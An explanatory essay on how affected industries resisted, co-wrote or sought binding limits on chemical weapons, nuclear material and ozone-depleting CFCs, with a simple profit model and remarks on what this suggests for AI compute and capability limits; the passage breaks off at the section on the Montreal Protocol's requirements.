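# How affected industries have shaped binding limits on dangerous technologies, and what this suggests about AI developers

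## What a binding limit asks of an industry, and why a firm might want one

A binding limit is a rule in a treaty or law that caps or bans a technology, or sets conditions on making or using it, with legal consequences for anyone who breaks the rule. Over the past century governments have negotiated such limits on chemical and biological weapons, nuclear material and the gases that thin the ozone layer, and in the 2020s they have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies make many of these things or their ingredients. The limits therefore apply, often years later, to companies that had no vote in the negotiations, though many had considerable influence over them. Some of these companies fought the limits, others helped draft them, and a few asked for them.

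### From treaty to factory

A treaty binds states rather than firms. After signing a treaty, a government has to ratify it. In the United States this takes the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always block it. The legislature then usually has to pass an implementing law, because in most countries only a domestic statute can fine a company, jail its managers or require it to admit foreign inspectors. Firms can lobby at each of these stages, and a firm that loses at one may still win at the next.

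Domestic law can also go further than the treaty. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, three years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and ordered an eventual ban on a refrigerant that chemical companies were already selling as a replacement for the gases the protocol covered. In a federal country, a national law may also preempt, or override, state and local laws on the same matter. A company that faces a dozen different state rules may care about preemption as much as about anything else in the national bill.

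States that accept a limit want to verify that others are keeping to it, and much of the burden on a law-abiding firm comes from this verification. The mildest form is a declaration, which reports what a company made, where, in what quantity and sometimes for whom. In a routine inspection, inspectors make a scheduled visit to a declared site and compare the plant with the paperwork. Cameras, seals and meters can monitor a process between visits. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, at another state's request, and a firm can do little to prepare for it.

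Inspection visits take up staff time and may interrupt production. Firms can estimate those costs, but they find it harder to estimate the cost of exposing confidential business information, such as processes, recipes and customer lists, that an inspector could reveal to a rival. An inspector who notes the temperatures, catalysts and feedstock at a chemical plant may leave with the result of ten years' research, and may come from a country where the plant's main competitor has its headquarters.

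For AI, the rules under discussion mostly take one of two forms. A compute limit caps or sets conditions on the computing power a developer may use to train or run a model, measured in operations or chips. Chips are physical goods that leave sales records, which helps with verification, but a fixed threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get more out of each operation. A capability limit is a ban or condition that applies once tests show that a model can do a particular thing, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, regardless of how much computing power went into it. This targets the danger more directly but depends on the quality of the tests. Both kinds of limit first affect frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.

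### Resist, co-write, seek

A company that sees a limit coming can resist it, which means opposing having the limit at all. It can co-write the limit, which means accepting that there will be one and working on its terms, such as which products it covers, when it takes effect, and what inspectors may look at. Or it can seek the limit by asking governments to adopt it. A single firm may take all three stances, in turn or at the same time. For example, it may call for an international agreement in one capital while lobbying against a bill in another.

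Public statements are weak evidence of which stance a firm has taken. In the 1970s DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases), pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. In the same years, Maxwell and Briscoe report, it urged Congress and the agencies to put off any rule for two or three years. The pledge may well have been sincere, but it required no action at the time and left open what would count as credible. The text a firm asks for is better evidence, because a company can welcome a limit in a speech and then propose a threshold that none of its own products would reach.

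A firm's spending is also worth examining, and not only its spending on lobbying. A firm that pays for research on substitutes, meaning products or methods it can sell or use in place of the limited one, is preparing to live under a rule. DuPont withdrew its funding for substitutes in the early 1980s, when the pressure for regulation eased. Falkner notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) that the company decided to revive the program in 1986, before governments had signed the treaty. Anyone following that budget would have had a fair idea of DuPont's position. Calls for regulation from AI developers should be checked against their spending in the same way.

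### The support condition

A firm that agrees to a limit on its own product usually does so because it expects to be regulated anyway. It compares the treaty with what it thinks will happen without one, which may be a stricter domestic rule.

Write T for the firm's profit under the treaty, D for its profit under the domestic rule it fears, N for its profit with no rule at all, and p for the chance that the domestic rule comes if the treaty does not. The firm gains from the treaty if

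T > p × D + (1 − p) × N.

The right-hand side is the firm's expected profit without a treaty. When D is smaller than N, supporting the treaty pays only if p, the chance of a domestic rule, exceeds (N − T) / (N − D).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm would earn 100 with no rule, 40 under a harsh domestic rule and 75 under the treaty. It supports the treaty if p exceeds 25/60, or about 0.42. A rival without a substitute would earn only 50 under the treaty and the same as the first firm otherwise, so it supports the treaty only if p exceeds 50/60, or about 0.83. A third firm has a substitute so good that the treaty raises its profit to 110. It supports the treaty at any p, even if nobody is threatening a domestic rule.

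If all three firms put p at 0.6, each expects 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64 without a treaty. The first firm gains 11 from the treaty, the third gains 46, and the rival without a substitute loses 14. The firms will disagree about the treaty even if they belong to the same trade association and have identical views about the danger of the product.

The third firm has a reason to seek a limit. The first would rather have no rule, but while the threat of a domestic rule lasts, it has good reason to help write the treaty, since better drafting raises T. If the treaty's verification clauses expose enough secrets to cut the first firm's treaty profit from 75 to 60, its threshold for accepting the treaty rises from 0.42 to 0.67, and at p = 0.6 it switches from supporting the treaty to opposing it. The severity of the threatened domestic rule matters as well as its likelihood. If that rule were mild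 enough to leave the firm 70, the firm would accept a treaty worth 75 only if p were above 0.83.

T can be higher than D even when the treaty and the domestic rule impose the same requirements, because the treaty also applies to foreign competitors, creating what companies call a level playing field. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont preferred the Montreal Protocol to stricter domestic regulation, and its support also depended on assurances that European producers could not gain an advantage from the treaty's provisions.

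The condition simplifies a lot in two places. It treats the treaty and the domestic rule as alternatives, but Congress showed in 1990 that a firm can get both. It also treats p as fixed, though firms spend heavily to change it. Lobbying against a domestic bill lowers p, and voluntary restraint may lower it too. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1999) models firms that restrain themselves to head off political action, which works when organizing for a law is costly for consumers. A voluntary pledge can therefore be a way to avoid a binding limit, even if it looks from outside like a step toward one. The condition also leaves out executives' sincere beliefs about the danger, which may sway them when the options are about equally profitable.

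### Theories of why firms back rules

Economists and political scientists studied parts of this problem long before anyone proposed limiting AI. The best-known claim is from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers want to suppress margarine) and help with fixing prices.

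Control of entry matters most in Stigler's account, and his example is the quota on oil imports. The quota cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. A cap on a dangerous product can work the same way if regulators allocate the permitted amount by past production. Stigler's theory therefore predicts that firms will seek such limits and propose licenses and quotas for companies already in the business.

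People now call the general idea regulatory capture, meaning that a rule or regulator is shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. He allowed for rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but regarded them as exceptional. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The charge of overclaiming has some force for dangerous technologies, since a ban on a firm's main product looks much more like the whiskey tax than the oil quota.

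Stigler took his explanation of why voters put up with such rules from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) starts from the free rider problem: if a law benefits everyone in a group, each member gets the benefit whether or not that member paid for the campaign. In a group of ten equal members, each receives a tenth of what its own effort yields, which may be enough to justify acting, but in a group of a million each receives only a millionth. So industries with few firms organize, and consumers mostly don't. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He also cites a finding that in almost half of trade associations, a handful of members bore nearly 50 percent of the cost, which is a reason to ask who funds an association before treating its position as that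 of the whole industry.

Olson's reasoning suggests that an industry will resist a limit on a dangerous technology. The cost falls on a few producers who know exactly what they stand to lose, while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone who would otherwise be harmed.

The evidence for Olson's view of business is weaker than its fame suggests. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (Hansen, Mitchell and Drope, 2005) reviewed 15 American studies of whether concentrated industries lobby more. None gave clear support, and only four gave even mixed support. *Lobbying and the collective action problem* (Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle, 2014) used World Bank surveys of 29,000 to 48,000 firms in up to 74 countries and found no link between an industry's concentration and its firms' lobbying. The surveys recorded whether a firm had lobbied or belonged to a business association, but not what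 the firm wanted or whether it succeeded, so they test only part of the theory. The 2014 paper also cites research in which a firm's own features, such as its size, sales to the government and exposure to regulation, do predict lobbying. This fits the support condition, which applies to each firm separately.

Stigler and Olson mostly treat an industry as a bloc, whereas *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if, at its existing output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a safety standard adds $2 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $10 to the cost of each additional unit at the small firms, and the price rises by $6. The dominant firm then makes $4 more on every unit.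 No rival has to go bankrupt, and the dominant firm doesn't have to sell at a loss, as it would in a price war. The effect is stronger when buyers cannot easily do without the product.

Raising rivals' costs here means backing a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. A firm can get T above N this way even without a substitute. Salop and Scheffman were writing about antitrust and mention regulation only as one of several devices, along with supplier boycotts and exclusive dealing. Their argument predicts a split industry, with the leader asking for demanding standards and the small firms protesting.

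Stigler's own figures suggest that regulation does not always favor large firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. He argued that this was because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The economist Sam Peltzman points instead to drug approval and the American banking rules of 2010, whose administrative costs large firms can bear more easily; many smaller banks left the business, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Both can be right, because a legislator can use quotas to favor small firms in the district, while paperwork costs roughly the same for a firm of any size and so burdens small firms most. A treaty can include both quotas and paperwork, which is one more reason to read the clauses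 that a firm proposes.

This doesn't explain why such rules are popular. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) takes its title from the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, welcomed them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He predicts that the most successful rules will combine a real public concern with a private gain, and that firms which have adapted to a rule will defend it. He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". It is easy to apply after the event because almost any law benefits someone, but finding a group that benefited doesn't show that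 the law would have failed without its support.

In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell (1994) studied environmental cases and concluded that regulation works best when it gives the regulated firms something tangible. In what they call a Stiglerian situation, the firms gain and the costs are widely dispersed. The rule tends to be stable because the firms lobby for it. In an Olsonian situation, the costs fall on a few and the benefits go to many, so the losers mobilize and the rule is unstable. Stigler regarded regulation that served the industry as a burden on everyone else. But in an earlier version of their argument, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, Oye and Maxwell (1993) held that capture may advance the general interest in protecting a shared resource, at the expense of consumers and of firms that wanted to enter the market.

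They also think governments can turn an Olsonian situation into something closer to a Stiglerian one by compensating the losers. In the invented example, with p at 0.6, a payment worth a little over 14 would win over the rival that has no substitute. Someone has to fund the payment, though, and a firm that knows it could be paid has good reason to overstate its losses.

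## Chemical makers in 1926 and nuclear power firms in 1967 to 1972

In December 1926 the US Senate took up the Geneva Protocol, a ban on using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, and American chemists lobbied hard against it. The ban would have placed very little burden on chemical companies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), negotiated in the late 1960s, placed a much heavier burden on companies that built reactors and made nuclear fuel, because foreign inspectors would enter their plants. Yet the United States stayed out of the protocol for half a century, while the NPT took effect in 1970 with inspection rules that met many of the companies' complaints.

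### What the chemists opposed

Delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on June 17, 1925. It forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but leaves states free to develop, make and stockpile them (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Because it is a contract among its parties, if one of them uses gas, its opponents may reply with gas. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they ratified. The protocol does not provide for any inspections, including of chemical plants.

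Delegates to the League of Nations had considered going further. According to Zanders, they realized in the early 1920s that many battlefield poisons also had commercial uses. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that preventing manufacture would be harder than controlling guns and ammunition. At the 1925 conference the Americans first proposed a ban on exporting gas weapons. Other delegates rejected it because it would have favored countries with a chemical industry over those that had to import.

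American chemical companies did have an indirect stake. Dye makers had expanded during the First World War, when German imports stopped, and Congress protected them afterward with import controls and high tariffs. One of their arguments for protection was that a dye plant could switch quickly to making war gas. A treaty banning gas would have weakened that argument and therefore their trade protection, which was the kind of barrier to competitors that Stigler thought industries want most from the state.

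The American Chemical Society's council adopted a resolution against the protocol on August 3, 1925, within seven weeks of its signing. Members meeting in Los Angeles declared the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety. The society then lobbied every senator. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg met its representatives in November 1926 but could not get them to compromise.

The society was not a trade association, although people often treat its campaign as the industry's. Alan Nixon (1973), a later president, told the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the society had no member companies, but that industry employed about 70 percent of its member chemists and engineers. The proportion may have been different in 1926. At least 500 members had served during the war in the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which developed and made gas, and many of them wanted the service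 to survive. Loyalty to old colleagues and concern for an employer's business would both have given them reason to support the campaign.

### The army's gas service and its allies

The Chemical Warfare Service had the most to lose. Faith (2010), in *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government*, describes how General Amos Fries, who led the service, started a publicity campaign in September 1919, almost six years before the protocol existed. Fries gathered a small group of former officers. One organized the service's veterans to lobby Congress. Another, Charles Richardson of the International Coal Products Corporation, used his contacts in the chemical industry to publicize the service. The service also looked for peacetime uses for its gases. It had some success with insecticides, but its barnacle-repelling paint failed.

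Opponents of the protocol relied on two arguments: countries would ignore the ban in wartime, and gas was more humane than bombs and bullets (Meselson, 1969, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*). They supported the second argument with figures from the army's Surgeon General, who had counted 70,552 American gas casualties, of whom 1,221, or 1.7 percent, died. But as Faith points out, these figures came from hospitals, so they omitted soldiers whom gas killed outright. In 1917, German prisoners told British officers of attacks in which a quarter or more of the casualties died. The army's records include a summary of the officers' report with Fries's name on it, so he probably knew that the low figure was open to doubt.

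Veterans' groups gave the campaign against the treaty a moral authority that chemists and gas officers lacked. The American Legion's legislative committee called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare", according to the online history *U.S. Ratification Failure*. *Poison Gas*, a newspaper report of November 1926, describes Legion members appealing to President Calvin Coolidge to withdraw his support. Ordinary members may not have agreed. Representative Hamilton Fish, who had helped write the preamble to the Legion's constitution, told the House that he could get 90 percent of the members of any Legion post to vote for the treaty. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported his remark in *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927), a pamphlet supporting ratification, and warned there that rejection would attract large amounts of capital into chemicals for war.

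On the Senate floor, James Wadsworth, chairman of the Military Affairs Committee, spoke for the gas service, and Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana spoke for the chemists and their industry. The protocol's supporters could not get the two-thirds majority they needed, and the State Department withdrew the treaty without a vote.

### How much the industry mattered

Meselson names the gas service, the American Legion, the American Chemical Society and "segments of the chemical industry" as the organizers of the opposition, without ranking them. Faith's evidence suggests that the service led it. Its officers began the campaign, wrote much of the material and recruited industrial contacts. The companies still share some responsibility, but it is hard to find a decision in 1926 in which their profits were the deciding factor.

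The Senate's record also counts against a purely commercial explanation. In 1922 it approved a treaty with essentially the same ban on gas, and nobody voted against it. That treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. The chemical companies' interests were much the same in 1926, but political conditions had changed. In 1922 the Senate voted seven weeks after the signing, and President Harding had appointed a committee of prominent citizens to press for approval. In 1926 the opponents had almost 18 months to organize, and Meselson reports that the Coolidge administration did almost nothing to prepare its case.

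The military was also divided. The navy's General Board had endorsed a complete ban on gas warfare at the time of the earlier treaty. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, wrote to the protocol's sponsor during the 1926 debate to urge ratification, and Faith quotes a former army chief of staff who called gas warfare "barbarous". The opposition came from one small branch of the army that feared being abolished. The public seems to have stayed skeptical of the branch's claims that gas was humane, but the branch needed only a third of the Senate to block ratification.

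The protocol took effect in 1928 without the United States. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, but the main powers of the Second World War did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Meselson attributes this to fear of retaliation, widespread disgust and officers' doubts about the weapon's value, and credits the protocol with giving both sides a clear standard. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first. The Senate's inaction left the country free of any treaty obligation, but it did not lead to American gas attacks in that war.

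In August 1970 President Richard Nixon sent the protocol back to the Senate with his *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Geneva Protocol of 1925*. The chemists had changed their minds by then, and their society reversed its 1925 resolution a month later. Its president's letter shows that in 1973 it endorsed approval without the administration's reservation for tear gas and herbicides. President Gerald Ford signed the ratification in January 1975, years before chemical companies helped write the rules of a full ban on chemical weapons.

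### Article III and the fear of inspectors

Under the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, every member except the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promises not to acquire such weapons. Article III also obliges these members to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that some people now want to copy for AI. The treaty does not require the five weapon states to accept safeguards, so a fuel factory in West Germany or Japan would have to admit inspectors while an American or Soviet one would not.

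West German manufacturers were then trying to sell reactors abroad in competition with General Electric and Westinghouse. German and Dutch engineers were also developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and German researchers were working on breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. Companies feared that inspections would interrupt production and that inspectors would pass their secrets to competitors or to the Soviet bloc. Japanese companies had similar worries. They also did not want the IAEA to treat Japan's plants more strictly than those of West Germany and its partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which already had its own inspectors.

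The companies' complaints are hard to separate from their governments'. The West German government disliked a treaty that would make its inferior status permanent, and Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained in February 1967 of an "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow. The government preferred not to press some of its objections in public, and industrial espionage was a respectable one to raise. Companies that had spent years on a process were also genuinely worried about espionage.

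On December 2, 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to IAEA safeguards, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Johnson's offer would not protect German companies' trade secrets, but it would expose American companies to the same risk and interruptions, making competition somewhat fairer. The offer had less effect in practice than it promised, because the agreement that carried it out took effect only in 1980, the US government could remove a plant from the list of those eligible for inspection, and the IAEA had little reason to spend a tight budget looking for diversion to weapons in a country that already had thousands of them. The Soviet Union made no comparable offer until the 1980s.

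At West Germany's Karlsruhe nuclear research center, breeder project director Wolf Häfele and his colleagues also proposed a different way to inspect. Inspectors could use instruments to measure the nuclear material as it passed a few chosen points, and treat the process in between as a closed box, rather than roam the plant. West Germany got this principle into the treaty's preamble, and Article III requires safeguards to avoid hampering economic or technological development. At this stage the nuclear industry and its governments were writing the limit together. But Karlsruhe was mainly publicly funded, so the idea that suited the companies best did not come from them alone.

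### INFCIRC/153, clause by clause

The treaty left the details to agreements between each state and the IAEA. A committee of member states negotiated a model for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971. Specialists call it INFCIRC/153, after its number in the agency's series of information circulars.

Paragraph 4 sets general terms for safeguards. They must not hamper a state's economic and technological development or cause "undue interference" in the running of its facilities, and they must be consistent with the prudent management of a nuclear plant. The paragraph gives no test of when interference becomes undue, and an operator could cite it against almost any inconvenient request.

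Paragraph 5 requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also bars the agency from passing what it learns to any state, organization or person, with a narrow exception for its own board and for staff who need the information. An earlier set of IAEA safeguards rules, INFCIRC/66, already protected such secrets and forbade staff to disclose them without authorization, so the dispute over the NPT extended and strengthened an existing protection.

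Under paragraph 6, the agency should track the flow of nuclear material with instruments at "certain strategic points", which is the Karlsruhe principle. It should concentrate on the stages where someone could readily make weapons from the material, and do as little as it can elsewhere. In routine inspections, its inspectors may go only to the strategic points agreed with the state, and may look at the plant's records.

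The IAEA text then limits what information inspectors receive. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. If a state regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, inspectors must study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can ask for a special accounting zone around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without seeing inside. It can also object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. This right dealt fairly directly with the German fear of Soviet-bloc inspectors.

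Several clauses deal with cost and scale. The agency pays for extra measurements that its inspectors request. Safeguards do not apply to uranium mining or ore processing, and a state can have small amounts exempted, including up to ten metric tons of natural uranium. Routine inspections at an ordinary power reactor may take no more than a sixth of one inspector's working year, or about 50 days.

Governments accepted inspection of far more material in exchange for less freedom for inspectors at each site. The IAEA has explained that its earlier agreements dealt with particular facilities or materials, whereas INFCIRC/153 covers a state's whole fuel cycle.

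The countries that had complained most accepted these terms. The Euratom states negotiated a joint agreement under which the IAEA uses Euratom's own inspections, and West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975. Japan secured comparable treatment and ratified in 1976. The best-known theft of centrifuge secrets in those years was by a subcontractor's employee, not an inspector. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later ran Pakistan's enrichment program, took designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor of the centrifuge project.

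### Counting plutonium

INFCIRC/153 turned safeguards into a form of bookkeeping. An operator divides a plant into zones, called material balance areas, and records everything that enters and leaves each one. At intervals the operator stops to measure what is there. The inspectors check the records, take their own measurements and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

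Suppose a small plant starts the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 195. It should have 45 kilograms left, but the measurement at the end of the year shows 43.5, so 1.5 kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken them, or they may never have existed, since every measurement has some error.

The agreements' stated aim is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of material, a term the text does not define. The IAEA later set the significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. The 1.5 kilograms missing in the example are less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

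Whether inspectors would notice a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for a bomb, depends on the size of the plant. If the typical error in the balance is 1 percent of the plutonium received, it is 2 kilograms at the small plant, and a loss of 8 kilograms would stand out. A large commercial plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel might handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so the same 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the loss. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms there with 95 percent confidence and few false alarms, inspectors would need an error of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 percent of the plutonium handled.

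Better instruments and more frequent material balances reduce the problem, and cameras and seals can show that nobody opened a storage area. But material accounting is weakest at the largest plants, where a stricter check would also cost the operator the most in interrupted production.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards under an INFCIRC/153 agreement. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors to whom the UN Security Council had given much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons program. It had tried to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets and was working on centrifuges, mostly at sites it had never declared. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research center where IAEA inspectors had regularly visited only the buildings with declared material. The IAEA has acknowledged that its system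 had focused mainly on material and activities that states declared.

The industry's demands explain part of what happened at Tuwaitha, in Iraq. Companies had asked for inspectors to have access only at agreed points and for as little disclosure as possible, and they got both. Rules written to keep inspectors away from a German company's process also kept them away from a building next to the ones they inspected at Tuwaitha.

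They explain much less about the undeclared sites. More thorough inspection of declared plants would not have found an undeclared factory. INFCIRC/153 also gave the agency more authority than it used. Its basic clause covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, declared or not, and the agency could request a special inspection if it found a state's information inadequate. Before 1991 it had never used that power to look for an undeclared site. Governments with spy satellites rarely shared what they knew, and the agency's board, which is made up of governments, did not press it to search.

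Governments also had their own reasons for wanting limits on inspections. *International Safeguards*, an account of the system's development, describes INFCIRC/153 as a compromise. The states that wanted stronger inspections included the United States and the Soviet Union, which would not have been subject to them. Many of the states that would be subject wanted to protect their civilian nuclear programs and their sovereignty. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, former IAEA inspectors from the United States publicly questioned whether safeguards would have caught misuse of the reactor in time, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Despite this warning, governments left the system largely unchanged for another decade. The companies got narrow inspections of their own plants, but governments were mainly responsible for the failure to look anywhere else.

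### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the agency began to use its existing powers more fully, for example by asking for plant designs earlier, but it needed new legal authority for other changes. A committee of member states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol to provide that authority in 1996 and 1997, and the board approved it in May 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) documents the talks.

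In addition to its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialized equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces for dust, which may reveal enrichment or plutonium work that never appeared in the accounts. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the other buildings.

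A state can still protect commercial secrets by arranging "managed access", in which a company may cover equipment or restrict an inspector's route as long as the IAEA can answer the question that prompted the visit. The larger weakness is that the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it. In states that accept it, the wider access also benefits companies, because the IAEA can make fewer routine inspections of declared nuclear activities once it has concluded that the country has no undeclared ones. It began doing this in Japan in 2004.

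## CFC makers oppose, then support, a treaty, 1974 to 1992

Nuclear companies argued over how inspectors would behave in their plants, but the NPT left them free to build reactors. CFC makers faced a limit on the product itself, and they resisted it for twelve years. DuPont came to support a worldwide cap in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. The Montreal Protocol came between the two announcements, in 1987, and Falkner notes that writers often cite it as one of the clearest examples of business influence on an environmental agreement. DuPont did influence the treaty, but it asked for much less than its later reputation suggests.

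CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn or corrode metal, they are not toxic, and they cost little to make. By the 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts.

### Twelve years of resistance

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a loss of ozone would cause more skin cancer. Their account was still a hypothesis, and nobody had measured such a loss.

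DuPont then owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, it pledged to stop production if there was "reputable evidence" of a danger to health. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study from Greenpeace, quotes the advertisement and a trade magazine's report, two weeks later, that the company's chairman, Irving Shapiro, had called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish". Shapiro supported some regulation even while DuPont resisted limits on CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, he thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting environmental laws was counterproductive, and in 1976 he told a senior colleague to work with Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on drafting a law about testing new chemicals.

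DuPont and other chemical makers put $3 million to $5 million into research on the atmosphere. DuPont also warned about jobs. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Those figures covered everything that depended on CFCs in some way, and nobody was proposing to shut all of it down. The industry later estimated that a freeze on CFCs would cost the United States about $1 billion in total up to 2000.

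Customers began to abandon CFCs before the federal government banned them in aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and Oregon banned CFC sprays. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants nationwide, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

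The American ban on CFC sprays cost the companies that filled spray cans little, because they could switch to other propellants or to pumps. But American CFC makers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market. European governments refused to copy the ban, and producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays. American plants now had too much capacity, large customers demanded discounts, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had learned that a rule binding only one country's producers can hurt them.

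In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its limits on CFCs from sprays to other uses. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to stop this. The alliance faced little resistance because the public had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from spray cans, and the incoming Reagan administration disliked new regulation. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of how much ozone CFCs would eventually destroy, from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent.

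DuPont's chemists had identified several substitutes by the time the company cut off their funding, but some were toxic and the rest were too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never have competed with CFCs on price. His claim was self-serving but probably true, because a refrigerator maker had no reason to pay several times as much for a gas that cooled no better.

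### A cap without a cut

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this "hole", and scientists disagreed about the cause. CFC sales had recovered, as growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for lost sales in spray cans.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began calculating what would happen if this growth continued. They found significant ozone loss in nearly all their scenarios. The EPA said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the alliance, concluded that the United States would adopt a strict law of its own unless the industry acted first.

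The alliance announced its support for an international limit in September 1986. DuPont waited for that announcement and then made its own. In its position statement, DuPont called for an agreement under the United Nations to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It still saw no immediate danger from current emissions. But after ten years of citing scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, the company now argued that a limit was prudent because scientists could not yet say how much growth would be safe, and might not be able to for decades.

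In the statement, DuPont sought a global cap on CFCs but did not ask for any reduction. It urged the EPA to negotiate any further American rule with a committee that would include producers and users, and to keep the rule consistent with international agreements. DuPont thought it could sell substitutes in volume in about five years if governments or the market provided "the necessary incentives."

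European producers suspected a trick, thinking DuPont must have made a breakthrough in substitutes. In January 1987 their technical committee would accept a limit only if it left room for some growth. A month later, at negotiations in Vienna, chief American negotiator Richard Benedick accused some participants of caring more about "short-term profits" than about future generations. A New York Times report in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (1987) describes the European Community as divided, with West Germany close to the American position and Britain at the other extreme.

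### What the treaty required

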